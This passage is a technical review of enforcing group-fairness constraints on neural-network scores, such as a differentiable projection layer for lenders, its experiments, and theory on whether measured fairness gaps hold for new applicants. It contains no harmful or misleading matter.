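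The Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are all 0 or 1, deletes the directions of change that would alter an active gap and leaves the others alone. Suppose a batch has two people from each group, and the loss gradients for the corrected scores are −0.4 and −0.2 in group A and 0.3 and 0.1 in group B. Gradient descent would raise group A's average and lower group B's. Multiplying by the Jacobian turns the gradients into −0.15 and 0.05 for group A and 0.05 and −0.15 for group B. Both groups' gradients now average −0.05, so a step on the raw scores would raise both average scores equally. The differences between gradients within each group are unchanged.

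Troxell and colleagues describe this as preventing training from moving towards unfairness, but it also prevents movement away from it, so the loss doesn't push the network to narrow its raw gap. The network can keep producing unequal raw scores indefinitely, so the lender can't remove the layer after training.

The layer does not destabilise training. A projection onto a convex set never moves two points further apart, so the layer can't enlarge a gradient. Its Jacobian jumps where a limit becomes active or inactive, but the set of such points has zero volume. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, converges for networks with a projection onto linear constraints, using a suitable substitute for the Jacobian at these jumps. The proof is possible because the layer handles the constraint,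 so training itself is unconstrained. The proof doesn't guarantee that training finds the best network. The fairness layer is also more complicated because its constraint set changes with each batch's group membership.

### Training through the projection or projecting afterwards

The earlier example of failed correction shows what training through the layer can add. In that example, a linear model restricted to one input used the group instead of income, and scored everyone in group A at 0.95 and everyone in group B at 0.05. Projecting these scores so that both groups have the same average gives all 1,000 people a useless score of 0.5.

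If we now train the same model through the layer, with zero tolerance and all 1,000 applicants in one batch, it switches to using income. Using the group leaves the squared error at 0.25, because the layer removes any difference in group averages, while using income lowers it to 0.238. The corrected scores for high and low incomes are 0.54 and 0.23 in group A, and 0.77 and 0.46 in group B. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else, which is wrong for only 10% of applicants.

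The example also shows how little the constraint does to equalize decisions. Both groups' average scores are exactly 0.5, but the lender approves 86% of group A and 14% of group B.

Evidence from other fields supports preparing a network for the correction during training. *Only Project Once* (Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge, 2026) compared several methods on engineering and synthetic problems with non-linear constraints. Networks whose outputs were projected only at test time satisfied the constraints but generally gave poor solutions. The paper's own method performs one projection step during training but doesn't pass gradients through it. Instead, it measures how far the step moved the output and how much violation remains, and uses both to set the weights of penalties on the raw output. This method matched or beat methods that differentiate through many projection steps, and on a power-grid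 benchmark it trained 2.5 times faster than one of them.

Aebersold and colleagues also object that when the projection alone enforces the constraint during training, the network doesn't learn to satisfy it. The same is true of the fairness layer. Their study excludes constraints with a known linear form, so their results don't transfer directly. For a linear fairness constraint, one projection step leaves no violation, so their method would reduce to an adaptive penalty on the size of the shift. A network trained that way should have a smaller raw gap and depend less on the final correction.

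### From one batch to everyone

The layer enforces the limit separately in each batch. Let $p_b$ be group A's share of batch $b$, $\bar p$ its overall share, $\Delta$ the largest difference between the two, and $R$ the largest absolute value of any group's average in any batch. If every batch meets the tolerance, Troxell and colleagues prove that

$$\text{pooled gap}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\Delta R\left(\frac1{\bar p}+\frac1{1-\bar p}\right).$$

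The first section's example had two batches with opposite group mixes and approval rates of 80% and 20%. Each batch had a gap of zero, but the pooled gap was 48 percentage points. The formula gives a limit of 128 points, which is no help because a gap can't exceed 100. Subtracting 0.5 from every rate leaves the gaps unchanged but reduces $R$ from 0.8 to 0.3, which lowers the limit to 48 points, equal to the pooled gap.

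Suppose group A makes up 75% to 85% of the loan applicants in each batch, and all group averages lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With the same adjustment, the pooled gap can exceed the tolerance by at most 3.1 points.

The extra term disappears if every batch has the same mix of groups, which is easy to arrange in training. fairness_training's *Training Models*, part of the documentation for the layer's software package, describes a loader that draws batches with fixed group proportions and drops records that don't fit. A lender using the trained network can't keep the proportions fixed this way, because it can't drop applicants.

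### Applicants who arrive a few at a time

Small batches cause a second problem, because even a network that treats the groups equally overall will show a gap in most of them by chance. Suppose logits have a standard deviation of 2 and the same mean in both groups. In a batch with 16 people from group A and 4 from group B, the chance gap in average logits is about 0.9. With almost no tolerance, the layer then shifts every logit in group B by about 0.7 on average, only because of who happened to apply together. With 2,000 people in the same proportions, the average shift is about 0.07.

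For batches below a chosen size, Troxell and colleagues therefore replace the hard limit with a penalty whose weight changes as applicants arrive. For a batch of $n$ people, the algorithm picks the scores that minimise

$$\|y-z\|^2+\lambda\,n\,|\text{gap}(y)|,$$

then adds $\eta_t\,n\,(|\text{gap}|-\varepsilon)$ to $\lambda$, or sets $\lambda$ to zero if the result would be negative. The step size $\eta_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ at the $t$-th batch. This is the multiplier scheme from constrained training, but here it adjusts the outputs of a finished network.

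Suppose each batch has four applicants from group A and one from group B, a raw gap of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the first step size is 0.1, the corrected gaps in the first five batches are 0.5, 0, 0, 0.08 and 0.09, and later gaps settle at 0.1. The first five applicants get no correction, while the next ten have their gap reduced to 0, which is more than the tolerance requires. An applicant's result therefore depends on when they apply as well as on who else is in the batch.

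If the raw scores stay within a bounded distance of scores that meet the tolerance, the theorem guarantees that the long-run average of the batches' absolute gaps, weighted by batch size, is at most $\varepsilon$. In the proof, the excess over $\varepsilon$ after $T$ batches is at most of order $T^{-1/4}$, so halving this bound takes 16 times as many batches. According to fairness_training's *Inference*, the algorithm guarantees nothing after any finite number of batches. The constraint may hold much sooner in practice. In the sample output in fairness_training's *Example*, the gap is 0.042 after 62 batches of 64 people, with a tolerance of 0.05.

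This long-run average can also differ from the gap among all applicants. In the two-batch example above, the average is zero but the pooled gap is large. fairness_training's *Core Concepts* also distinguishes the two measures, and explains that they agree only if group proportions are constant. Even with constant proportions, gaps in opposite directions cancel when pooled, so the pooled gap can be smaller than the average but not larger.

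A batch must include members of both groups for there to be a gap between them, although Troxell and colleagues present the algorithm as suitable for arbitrarily small batches. The template code in fairness_training's *Custom Fairness Metrics* leaves out the penalty when one group is absent, so a lender using it to score applicants one at a time would never correct any of their scores.

### Loans and wages

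Troxell and colleagues compared the layer with two main alternatives. One trained an ordinary network and projected its outputs afterwards. The other added a fixed-weight penalty to the loss.

The first experiment predicted defaults among 2,102 small businesses in US government loan data. It required average logits to differ by at most 0.01 between rural and other businesses and between new and established ones. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Over 25 random splits of the data, the layer's AUC was on average 1.46% higher than that of projection after training. A penalty with a weight of 1,000 made the network predict the same outcome for everyone, and its AUC was about 45% lower. All three methods met the constraint on every split. The researchers also tried to tune the penalty but left the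 tuned version out of the comparison, because small increases in the weight often caused the same collapse.

The second experiment predicted the hourly wages of 1,200 employees so that a company could identify people it might be underpaying. Five attributes, including sex, age and marital status, defined ten overlapping groups. In each group, the average predicted wage had to match the average actual wage to within 0.0001 on the scale used for training.

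| Method | Groups within the limit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 10 of 10 | 0.0834 |
| Projection afterwards | 10 of 10 | 0.0838 |
| Penalty, weight 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| Penalty, weight 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |

The layer and projection were almost equally accurate, while the only penalty that met all ten limits had an error about 12% higher than the layer's. Troxell and colleagues prefer the layer mainly because projection lowered the predicted wages of 319 employees, by up to 5%, which they consider less transparent. This is a weak reason, because the layer also changes the network's raw outputs. Nobody treats those outputs as predictions, so the changes are not counted as lowered wage predictions.

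The wage constraint is also easier to meet than the penalty results suggest. Ordinary linear regression with an intercept and the five attributes as inputs meets it automatically on its training data, because its errors average zero in every group.

### Faces

The third set of experiments used two collections of face photographs. On CelebA, with over 200,000 images, networks predicted whether a person was smiling. On FairFace, with over 100,000, they predicted whether a person was over 30. The layer required average logits to be nearly equal across race and gender groups. The table gives accuracy for four standard architectures and a convolutional network trained from scratch.

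| Network | CelebA, layer | CelebA, projection | FairFace, layer | FairFace, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 91.8% | 88.8% | 80.8% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.4% | 88.5% | 76.2% | 74.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 77.5% | 75.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% | 89.3% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Trained from scratch | 81.4% | 80.9% | 67.3% | 67.0% |

Every network trained with the penalty scored about 50% on CelebA (50.1% for Swin-T) and 55% on FairFace, which suggests that the networks gave nearly everyone the same answer. The tiny tolerances help to explain this. They were 0.001 for CelebA and 0.0001 for FairFace, whereas a gap of 5 percentage points in probability near one half is about 0.2 in logits. Meeting them required very large penalty weights. The penalty squared the gaps between batch averages, which also discourages ordinary differences between people in the same group, and a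 large weight strengthens this effect.

With both tolerances ten times looser, the penalty reached 70.5% on CelebA with ResNet-18 and 64.5% with Swin-T. It still did far worse than the layer, but the comparison at the original tolerances exaggerates how badly a penalty would do at a level a lender might choose.

The layer's advantage over projection is more convincing, but the size of that advantage is uncertain. Across both tolerances, the layer was more accurate in 19 of 20 comparisons and tied in the other. When the tolerance was loosened, however, the layer's accuracy with Swin-T fell from 91.8% to 89.5% on CelebA and from 80.8% to 77.4% on FairFace. A looser tolerance should not make the best achievable network less accurate, so differences between training runs may be about as large as the gains over projection.

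### Synthetic data

The last experiments used 32 synthetic regression datasets, each with 40,000 records and very different average outcomes in the two groups. The groups' average predictions could differ by at most 0.05. The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of the 32 datasets, depending on the batch sizes. Its median improvement over the other methods was about 8% with training batches of 2,000 and about 20% with smaller ones. The main text gives the smaller batch size as 256, but an appendix table gives it as 20. The difference matters because the smaller group makes up only a fifth of the records in some datasets, so a batch of 20 would contain about four of its members.

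The penalty methods often violated the constraint even though the researchers had chosen the penalty weight using validation data. With batches of 2,000, they violated it 11 times. In seven of these cases the gap was seven times larger than intended, and in the other four it was more than 15 times the target.

The layer did worse than other methods on six to eight datasets that also required every prediction to lie between 0 and 3.5. Troxell and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck more easily in such a restricted region. This is probably because the layer's Jacobian cancels much of the gradient when a prediction is held at a limit. The targets average zero, so many people's raw predictions fall below 0 and the layer raises them to 0. The network then learns less from those people than it would if trained without the layer.

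### Accuracy in small batches

Troxell and colleagues also varied how many people the trained face networks scored at once. The table gives accuracy on FairFace, where the constraint covered 14 groups.

| People per batch | ResNet-18, hard projection | ResNet-18, streaming | ViT-B/16, hard projection | ViT-B/16, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 59.4% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| 32 | 70.4% | 70.0% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
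| 64 | 74.8% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

In a batch of 14 people, one from each group, equal group averages force everyone to have almost the same score. Accuracy is then close to the 55% that the collapsed penalty networks reached. On CelebA, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 88.9% with batches of 128 to 76.5% with batches of four.

The streaming algorithm should help most in the smallest batches, and the paper's text reports modest gains there. But the algorithm uses hard projection for all these batches at a size threshold of 4 and streaming at a threshold of 1,024, and the published figures are up to 2 points higher at a threshold of 4. Either the labels are swapped or streaming didn't help.

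### What the word "guaranteed" covers

fairness_training's developers advertise its layer as making violations "mathematically impossible on every batch". This is nearly true of average scores when the batch is large enough and contains both groups. But solvers stop at an approximate answer, so fairness_training's guide suggests setting a slightly stricter tolerance. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limitation in its own projection layer, whose outputs satisfy equality constraints exactly but can fall slightly outside other limits when the algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps.

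The guarantee covers average predictions, not yes-or-no decisions. The fairness_training guide recommends looking for alternatives if decisions have to be fair, and the loan and face experiments do not report how decisions differ between groups. A lender might miss this limit because the list of supported metrics calls the constraint "demographic parity".

The equalized odds version also needs each person's true label. It compares average scores among people with the same label, and fairness_training's formula uses that label directly. A lender doesn't know whether a new applicant will repay, so it can apply this version only to past applicants. The wage constraint likewise needs the actual wages. Equal average predictions is therefore the only built-in constraint in the package that can work for people whose outcomes are unknown.

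Even that version requires each new applicant's group, which raises the legal difficulties of group-based adjustment. The package also handles at most two attributes and treats them separately, so it can equalize averages between men and women and between two racial groups without equalizing them across the four combinations of sex and race.

The experiments support training through a projection over projecting afterwards, but they don't show that the layer beats the best alternatives. They leave out a penalty whose weight adapts during training. Ramirez and colleagues tested one on the same kind of constraint, an average predicted probability, and it reached the target across a broad range of step sizes. The experiments also leave out group thresholds chosen to equalise actual decisions.

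### Constraints on one output at a time

Other fields use layers of this kind with a stronger guarantee. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, enforce limits of the form $b^l(x)\le A(x)f(x)\le b^u(x)$ on a network's output for every single input $x$. Their layer has an explicit formula:

$$f(x)+A(x)^{+}\Big[\max\big(0,\,b^l(x)-A(x)f(x)\big)-\max\big(0,\,A(x)f(x)-b^u(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $A(x)^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse of the matrix. If the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second and the network produces 3 and 5, the layer returns 4 and 4. The formula works when the limits are compatible and no limit is redundant, which also means there can't be more rows in $A(x)$ than outputs.

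Min and Azizan prove that the layer doesn't restrict the network more than the constraint does. If ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class, networks with the layer can approximate every function in that class that meets the constraint. In one experiment, they trained a vehicle controller to avoid two obstacles and measured its average score on an objective where lower is better. Correcting a standard controller at each moment scored 948 and training a network through the layer scored 519, both without violations. Training with a penalty instead of the layer scored 480 but broke the safety limits.

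Group fairness doesn't fit this form, because it is a property of many people's scores together. A limit on one person's output can't equalise two groups' averages, so the fairness layer has to constrain the whole batch. This makes the approximation theorem much less useful, because a scoring rule that is fair across the population can still show a gap between groups in most batches by chance. The layer would alter the rule's scores in those batches, so it can't reproduce the rule exactly. HardNet's guarantee, by contrast, applies to each input on its own, whatever population it comes from.

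### Training through the decision itself

Differentiable optimisation layers can also calculate decisions instead of correcting scores. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, study organisations that predict how much each person would benefit from a resource, such as medical care, and then divide a limited supply. They argue that making only the predictions or only the allocation fair can fail. If a model underestimates the benefits to a disadvantaged group, a policy that equalises predicted benefits may give that group more than its true benefits justify. If the predictions are fair but the policy maximises total benefit, the group may get too little.

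Wang and Chen's method trains the predictor to reduce its average error, the difference in error between groups, and its regret. Regret is how much less fair the resulting allocation is than the one the organisation would have chosen with perfect predictions. Fairness is measured by a formula with an adjustable parameter, which sets how much total benefit the organisation will give up for a more equal distribution. Reducing regret requires calculating how a change in the predictions changes the allocation. Wang and Chen derive an explicit formula for this when there is a single budget, and use a differentiable optimisation layer for more complicated cases.

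The allocation layer guarantees that the allocation stays within the budget and other limits on resources. It doesn't cap the gap between groups, because both kinds of fairness are objectives that training trades off against accuracy. This suits an organisation that wants a fairer distribution but has no fixed limit on the gap. Unlike the fairness layer, the allocation layer accounts for what people actually receive.

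## Will a constraint met in training hold on new people?

The fairness layer recalculates its correction for every batch, so the gap between groups' average scores stays within the tolerance for new people too. A network that a lender constrains only during training makes no such correction, so its gap among new applicants can exceed the tolerance. This can happen by chance, because the network has adapted to its training records, or because the population has changed.

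### How precisely a sample measures a gap

Suppose a lender approves 30% of 200 people from group B. The 95% margin of error for that rate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{200}}=6.4\text{ points}.$$

Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so a margin of 2 points needs about 2,000 people from group B alone.

A measured gap between two groups includes the sampling error of both. In the original loan data, the 20-point gap in approval rates has a margin of error of 7.2 points. Nearly all of this comes from group B, and unlimited data on group A would reduce it only to 6.4. The gap in true positive rates has a larger margin, 10.6 points, because only 100 people in group B repay.

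To be 95% confident that the population gap is at most 5 points, the lender needs the measured gap plus a one-sided margin of error to stay below 5 points. With 800 people in one group, 200 in the other and approval rates near 30%, that margin is 6 points, so even a measured gap of zero isn't enough. The lender would need about 1,400 applicants in the same proportions if the measured gap were zero, and about 8,900 if it were 3 points. To show that the population gap is at most 1 point when the measured gap is half a point, it would need about 142,000.

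Very small tolerances therefore mean little outside the sample. Troxell and colleagues required the groups' average logits to match within 0.01 on data from 2,102 businesses. Suppose two equally large groups had exactly equal average logits in the population, and the logits had a standard deviation of 2. In a new sample of 2,102 businesses, the gap between the groups' averages would be below 0.01 only about 9% of the time.

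The largest gap that arises by chance grows with the number of groups compared. If a lender's true approval rate is 30% for each of ten groups and each rate is measured on 200 people, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 10 percentage points on average.

These calculations assume that the lender chose the network without looking at the sample. Constrained training uses the sample to choose the network, and it often stops with the measured gap at the tolerance. The population gap would then exceed the tolerance about half the time, even if the network had not adapted to its training records at all.

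### Why large networks overfit fairness

On the training data, a network that fits every label has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group. It therefore satisfies equalized odds exactly, and a penalty or multiplier for equalized odds has no violation left to correct. The network still makes mistakes on new people, and those mistakes can fall more heavily on one group.

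Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) show this pattern in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. They trained a network with 50 hidden units, deliberately larger than the task required, on 4,110 COMPAS records. As in the earlier COMPAS experiment, the constraint allowed each group's true positive rate to exceed the overall rate by at most 5 points. Without the constraint, the worst group exceeded this limit by only 0.4 points in training but by 4.6 points on test data. With it, the worst group was below the limit in training but still exceeded it by 3.8 points on test data. The earlier network had only 10 hidden units and, without the constraint, exceeded the limit by 11.5 points in training, so the constraint had a large training violation to correct.

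The demographic parity gap does not disappear in this way, because a network that fits every label still approves 62.5% of group A and 50% of group B. But a large network can meet the constraint by memorising exceptions. If it memorises 15 defaulters in group B and approves them, group B's approval rate rises to 57.5% and the training gap falls to 5 points. Those 15 people will not be among the new applicants, so the gap there may not change.

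Cherepanova and colleagues looked for fairness overfitting in much larger networks. They trained one to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using 80% of 223,413 images for training and 20% for validation. They tested it on a separate set of 234 images labelled by radiologists. The table shows the absolute difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

| Fairness term in the loss | Training | Validation | Test |
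|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal losses, on training data | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds, on training data | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact, on training data | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal losses, on validation data | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalized odds, on validation data | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Disparate impact, on validation data | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

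Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that fairness penalties can make a network less fair on new data, but the test set is too small to support this. If a fifth of the images show a given condition and the true AUC is 0.8 for both sexes, chance alone would make their measured AUCs differ by about 0.07 on average. On the validation set, which has about 44,700 images, the differences were small with or without a penalty. The experiment does show that the training data was uninformative. The unconstrained network's AUC was about 0.95 in training and 0.75 in validation, and there was almost no gap between the sexes in training for a penalty to reduce.

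Their face recognition results are stronger evidence. The networks were trained on more than 185,000 photographs of 9,177 people. The validation set had other photographs of the same people, while the test set had 9,177 photographs of 1,000 new people. The networks were less accurate on women, so one method required the network to separate each woman's features from everyone else's by a wider angle during training.

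| Photographs | Method | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of training people | Standard | 89.0% | 82.7% | 6.3 points |
| New photographs of training people | Wider angle for women | 87.5% | 86.1% | 1.4 points |
| New people | Standard | 94.9% | 90.7% | 4.2 points |
| New people | Wider angle for women | 93.8% | 85.7% | 8.1 points |

The correction worked on new photographs of people in the training data but nearly doubled the gap for people who were not in it. A validation set that shares people with the training data would not have revealed this. A penalty on the difference in losses also equalised training results but left the test gap close to its original size. Assigning wrong identities to 30% of the men's training images is a cruder method, but its effect did carry over to new people. It cut the test gap from 4.6 to 3.0 points and slightly raised women's accuracy,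 but wrong labels gave erratic results on the X-rays.

### What the theory of fairness overfitting adds

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, define the overfitting of a fairness measure as the gap expected in a new sample minus the gap in training. On COMPAS, they found this overfitting with ordinary training and with three fairness penalties, especially when there was little data. Some penalties made it slightly smaller than with ordinary training, and others made it up to twice as large.

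They also bound it. For demographic parity with $n$ training records and group sizes $n_A$ and $n_B$, the simplest version of the bound on average overfitting is

$$\sqrt{\frac n2\left(\frac1{n_A+2}+\frac1{n_B+2}\right)^{2} I}.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the trained network and the features and groups of its training records, which measures how much the network reveals about them. For groups of 800 and 200 people, the bound is $0.139\sqrt I$, about 1.6 times the $0.089\sqrt I$ for two groups of 500. For equalized odds, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and label. In the loan data, this bound is about three times as large as the one for demographic parity.

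The bound is hard to use directly. To limit average overfitting to 5 points in the loan data, $I$ could be at most 0.13, but the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question already carries 0.69, and $I$ is far higher for a network that memorises records. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive tighter bounds from how the fairness measure itself changes when training records change. These bounds tracked the measured overfitting closely, but each data point in the experiments took 1,050 training runs. They help to explain overfitting, but a lender could hardly use them to certify one network.

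The theory also led to a simple remedy, drawing half of each training batch from each group. On 2,500 COMPAS records, with sex as the group attribute, this cut the test gap from 2.6 to 0.3 points with a penalty on average predictions and from 9.8 to 0.8 with a penalty on statistical dependence. With a third method, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 12.6. Laakom and colleagues take these results as support for their theory. But they report only test gaps, and balanced batches also make the penalty less noisy, so the improvement may come from better training rather than less overfitting.

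Most such bounds apply after training. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives bounds on fairness gaps that a lender can compute from the data and minimise during training, so training produces both a model and a guarantee for it.

### Separate data for the constraint

Cherepanova and colleagues computed their validation penalties on held-out data, but they used the gradients to update the whole network, so it could overfit that data too. Cotter and colleagues use held-out data only to set the multipliers, which rise or fall according to the violation on that data. For given multipliers, they fit the parameters to the training set. The lender therefore fits one number per constraint to the held-out data instead of thousands of parameters. Woodworth and colleagues' correction on fresh data works for the same reason, but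 it relies on the structure of equalized odds.

The gain appears in the guarantee. Let $N$ be the number of held-out people, $m$ the number of constraints and $B$ the range of values that one person can contribute to a constraint. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the violation in the population differs from the held-out violation by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(10\tilde B/\nu)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{2N}},$$

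where $\tilde B$ is the largest absolute value of any loss or surrogate and $\nu$ is the chosen optimisation accuracy. The size of the network does not appear.

The lender needs two constraints to limit the difference in approval rates between the loan groups in both directions. Each person in group B counts five times in the calculation because the group makes up a fifth of the applicants, which gives $B=6.25$. With $\nu$ and $\delta$ at 0.05 and no surrogates larger than the constraints themselves, a margin of 5 points still requires about 140,000 held-out people.

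The theorem also applies to a random mixture of networks rather than a single network, and it assumes an optimiser that can nearly minimise the training objective for any multipliers. A second version uses gradient descent but requires strongly convex losses, which rules out ordinary networks. Both versions guarantee that constraint violations in the population are close to those on held-out data. For these violations to be near zero, some model must also satisfy the surrogate constraints by a large enough margin, which again depends partly on the size of the network.

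The experiments used simpler algorithms without these guarantees. The table shows how much the worst group exceeded its limit, averaged over 100 runs. "One set" means that the algorithm used all the data to set both the parameters and the multipliers, while "two sets" means that it used a separate half for each.

| Data and model | No constraint, test | One set, test | Two sets, test | Test error, one set and two |
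|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime by community, linear | 30.0 points | 2.2 points | −0.8 points | 17.3%, 19.9% |
| Business listings, lattice | 27.8 points | 7.3 points | 7.2 points | 22.2%, 22.1% |
| Census income, neural network | 7.5 points | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 15.6%, 16.9% |
| COMPAS, neural network | 4.6 points | 3.8 points | 0.4 points | 35.3%, 37.8% |

Using separate data removed most of the remaining violation on three of the four datasets. It did not help with the business listings, where neither version met the constraints even on the data used in its training. The method also made up to 2.6 more errors per hundred predictions, because only half of the records trained the parameters. Ramirez and colleagues describe it as one of the few methods that directly target the difference between training and use.

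Held-out data also becomes less reliable if the lender keeps reusing it. Suppose a lender tries 20 networks, each with a true gap of 10 points, and measures them on 800 people from one group and 200 from the other. If the measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be about 3 points. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) accounts for this reuse by adding up the information that each step reveals, including the choice of settings and the decision to stop. It also shows that making a measured parity gap carry over to the population requires limiting what a model reveals about people's groups and features together, not just about their groups.

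### Probably approximately correct constrained learning

Classical learning theory calls a class of models learnable if enough data yields a model that is probably almost as accurate as the best in the class. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, add the constraints to this definition. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned model's loss must be within $\epsilon$ of the best loss achievable under the constraints, and each average constraint may be exceeded by at most $\epsilon$. (This $\epsilon$ is an allowance on top of the lender's tolerance.)

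They prove that any learnable class is also learnable under constraints, if the losses are bounded. The required sample size has the same form as without constraints:

$$N\ge C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom models in the class can divide into approved and refused in every possible way. A class of networks that can fit any labels on some set of 10,000 records has $d\ge10{,}000$. For $\epsilon=0.05$, the formula then gives at least 4 million times $C$. Each constraint needs a sample of this size from its own distribution, so a constraint on group B needs that many people from group B. Such worst-case figures usually overstate the sample needed, but a lender cannot base a useful guarantee on them.

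This theorem also assumes that the lender solves the constrained problem on the sample, which is usually infeasible with a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore prove a second result for training with multipliers. It requires convex losses that change at a limited rate with the score. An approval rate jumps at the threshold, so the result can cover a surrogate for that rate but not the decisions themselves. The result also allows for an error that more data doesn't remove, because a network only approximates the ideal class of functions. According to Chamon and Ribeiro, this error affects accuracy but not the constraints.

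Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) disagree, arguing in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* that guarantees of this kind leave a constraint violation that no amount of data can remove. The earlier example with three networks shows how this can happen without convexity. At the best multiplier, the gap is right only when averaged over two networks, and one of them violates the constraint.

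Rahimi and colleagues measure this obstacle with one number that depends on the population and the class of models. If that number is zero, their method can get as close to meeting the constraints as the lender wants, given enough data. Otherwise, a violation of up to that size can remain. These results are for kernel methods, not neural networks, and require a further assumption about how the trained models behave as the data grows. Rahimi and colleagues also prove that for such flexible classes no sample size is enough for every population, so a lender who doesn't know the population can't work out in advance how much data to collect.

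### A test that can return no network

The Seldonian method avoids these difficulties by guaranteeing less. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, require an algorithm $a$ that receives data $D$ to satisfy

$$P\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

For a lender, $g$ is the population gap minus the tolerance. The probability is over the random draw of the data. The lender divides the data in two, trains a candidate network on one part by any method, and uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence limit for the gap. The algorithm returns the candidate if the limit is within the tolerance, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

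With 10,000 held-out applicants in the loan example's proportions, approval rates near 30% and a tolerance of 5 points, the margin is 1.9 points. A network with a measured gap of 2 points passes because its upper limit is 3.9 points, while one with a measured gap of 4 points fails because its upper limit is 5.9. True gaps of 2 and 4 points both meet the constraint, but a network with a true gap of 2 points would pass about 83% of the time, and one with a true gap of 4 points only about 22%.

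The test doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how well training worked, but its exactness depends on the statistical method used. Thomas and colleagues mention Student's t-test, which is approximate for most data, and Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any sample size but gives wider margins. For 200 people and an approval rate of 30%, the usual one-sided margin is 5.3 points and Hoeffding's is 8.7.

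A lender whose candidate model fails can't train another and test it on the same data. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025), which applies the method to representations, rules this out because of multiple comparisons. If 20 unfair candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

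"No Solution Found" counts as fair, so an algorithm can satisfy the guarantee by never returning a model. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) acknowledges this, and therefore also aims for the chance of finding a fair model, if a useful one exists, to approach certainty as the data grows. An algorithm is most likely to return no model when the tolerance, the permitted error probability and the dataset are all small, according to *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023). Because returning no model counts as fair, the guarantee also doesn't imply that 95% of the returned models are fair. If an algorithm returned a model for only 6 of 100 datasets, 5 of those 6 could be unfair.

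Thomas and colleagues tested their approach by predicting the university grades of 43,303 students from nine entrance exams. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Two Seldonian regression models kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 grade points, with approximately 95% probability.

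### Two runs can give different gaps

A held-out test result applies only to the network tested. Retraining with the same code can produce a different network, because training starts from random parameters and goes through the records in random order. Even a fixed random seed doesn't always make runs identical, since parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

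In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues studied 22 bias mitigation techniques and five baselines. Fairness measures varied by up to 12.6% between runs with the same data, settings and seed. Only about a third of the papers they surveyed had used several identical runs, so some published differences between methods may be due to chance.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of the variation to the order of the records during training. Predictions for under-represented groups are especially unstable. Changing the order in a single epoch substantially changed the groups' accuracy but had little effect on overall accuracy. A lender could therefore get a small measured gap by choosing when to stop training. It has to repeat the held-out test after every retraining, on data it didn't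 use to choose when to stop.

### When the population changes

All the guarantees above assume that new people come from the same population as the data, or that this holds within each group. Zamani and colleagues allow data to arrive in stages from different populations, but their bound covers the weighted mixture of those stages, not a future population. They also do not claim robustness to adversarial changes.

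How a change in applicants affects the gaps between groups depends on what changes and on the fairness criterion. If the lender gets more applicants from group B and nothing changes within either group, all the gaps stay the same. Suppose instead that both groups have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 16.7%, and group B's repayment rate falls from 50% to 40%. If repayers and defaulters look the same as before, equalized odds still holds, but the gap in approval rates grows from 6.7 to 12 percentage points.

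Equalized odds can fail if the distribution of features changes among people with the same label. Suppose the lender approves only people with a high income, and 80% of repayers in both groups have a high income. If it opens in a region where the share is still 80% for group A but only 60% for group B, the gap in true positive rates goes from 0 to 20 points, though the network hasn't changed.

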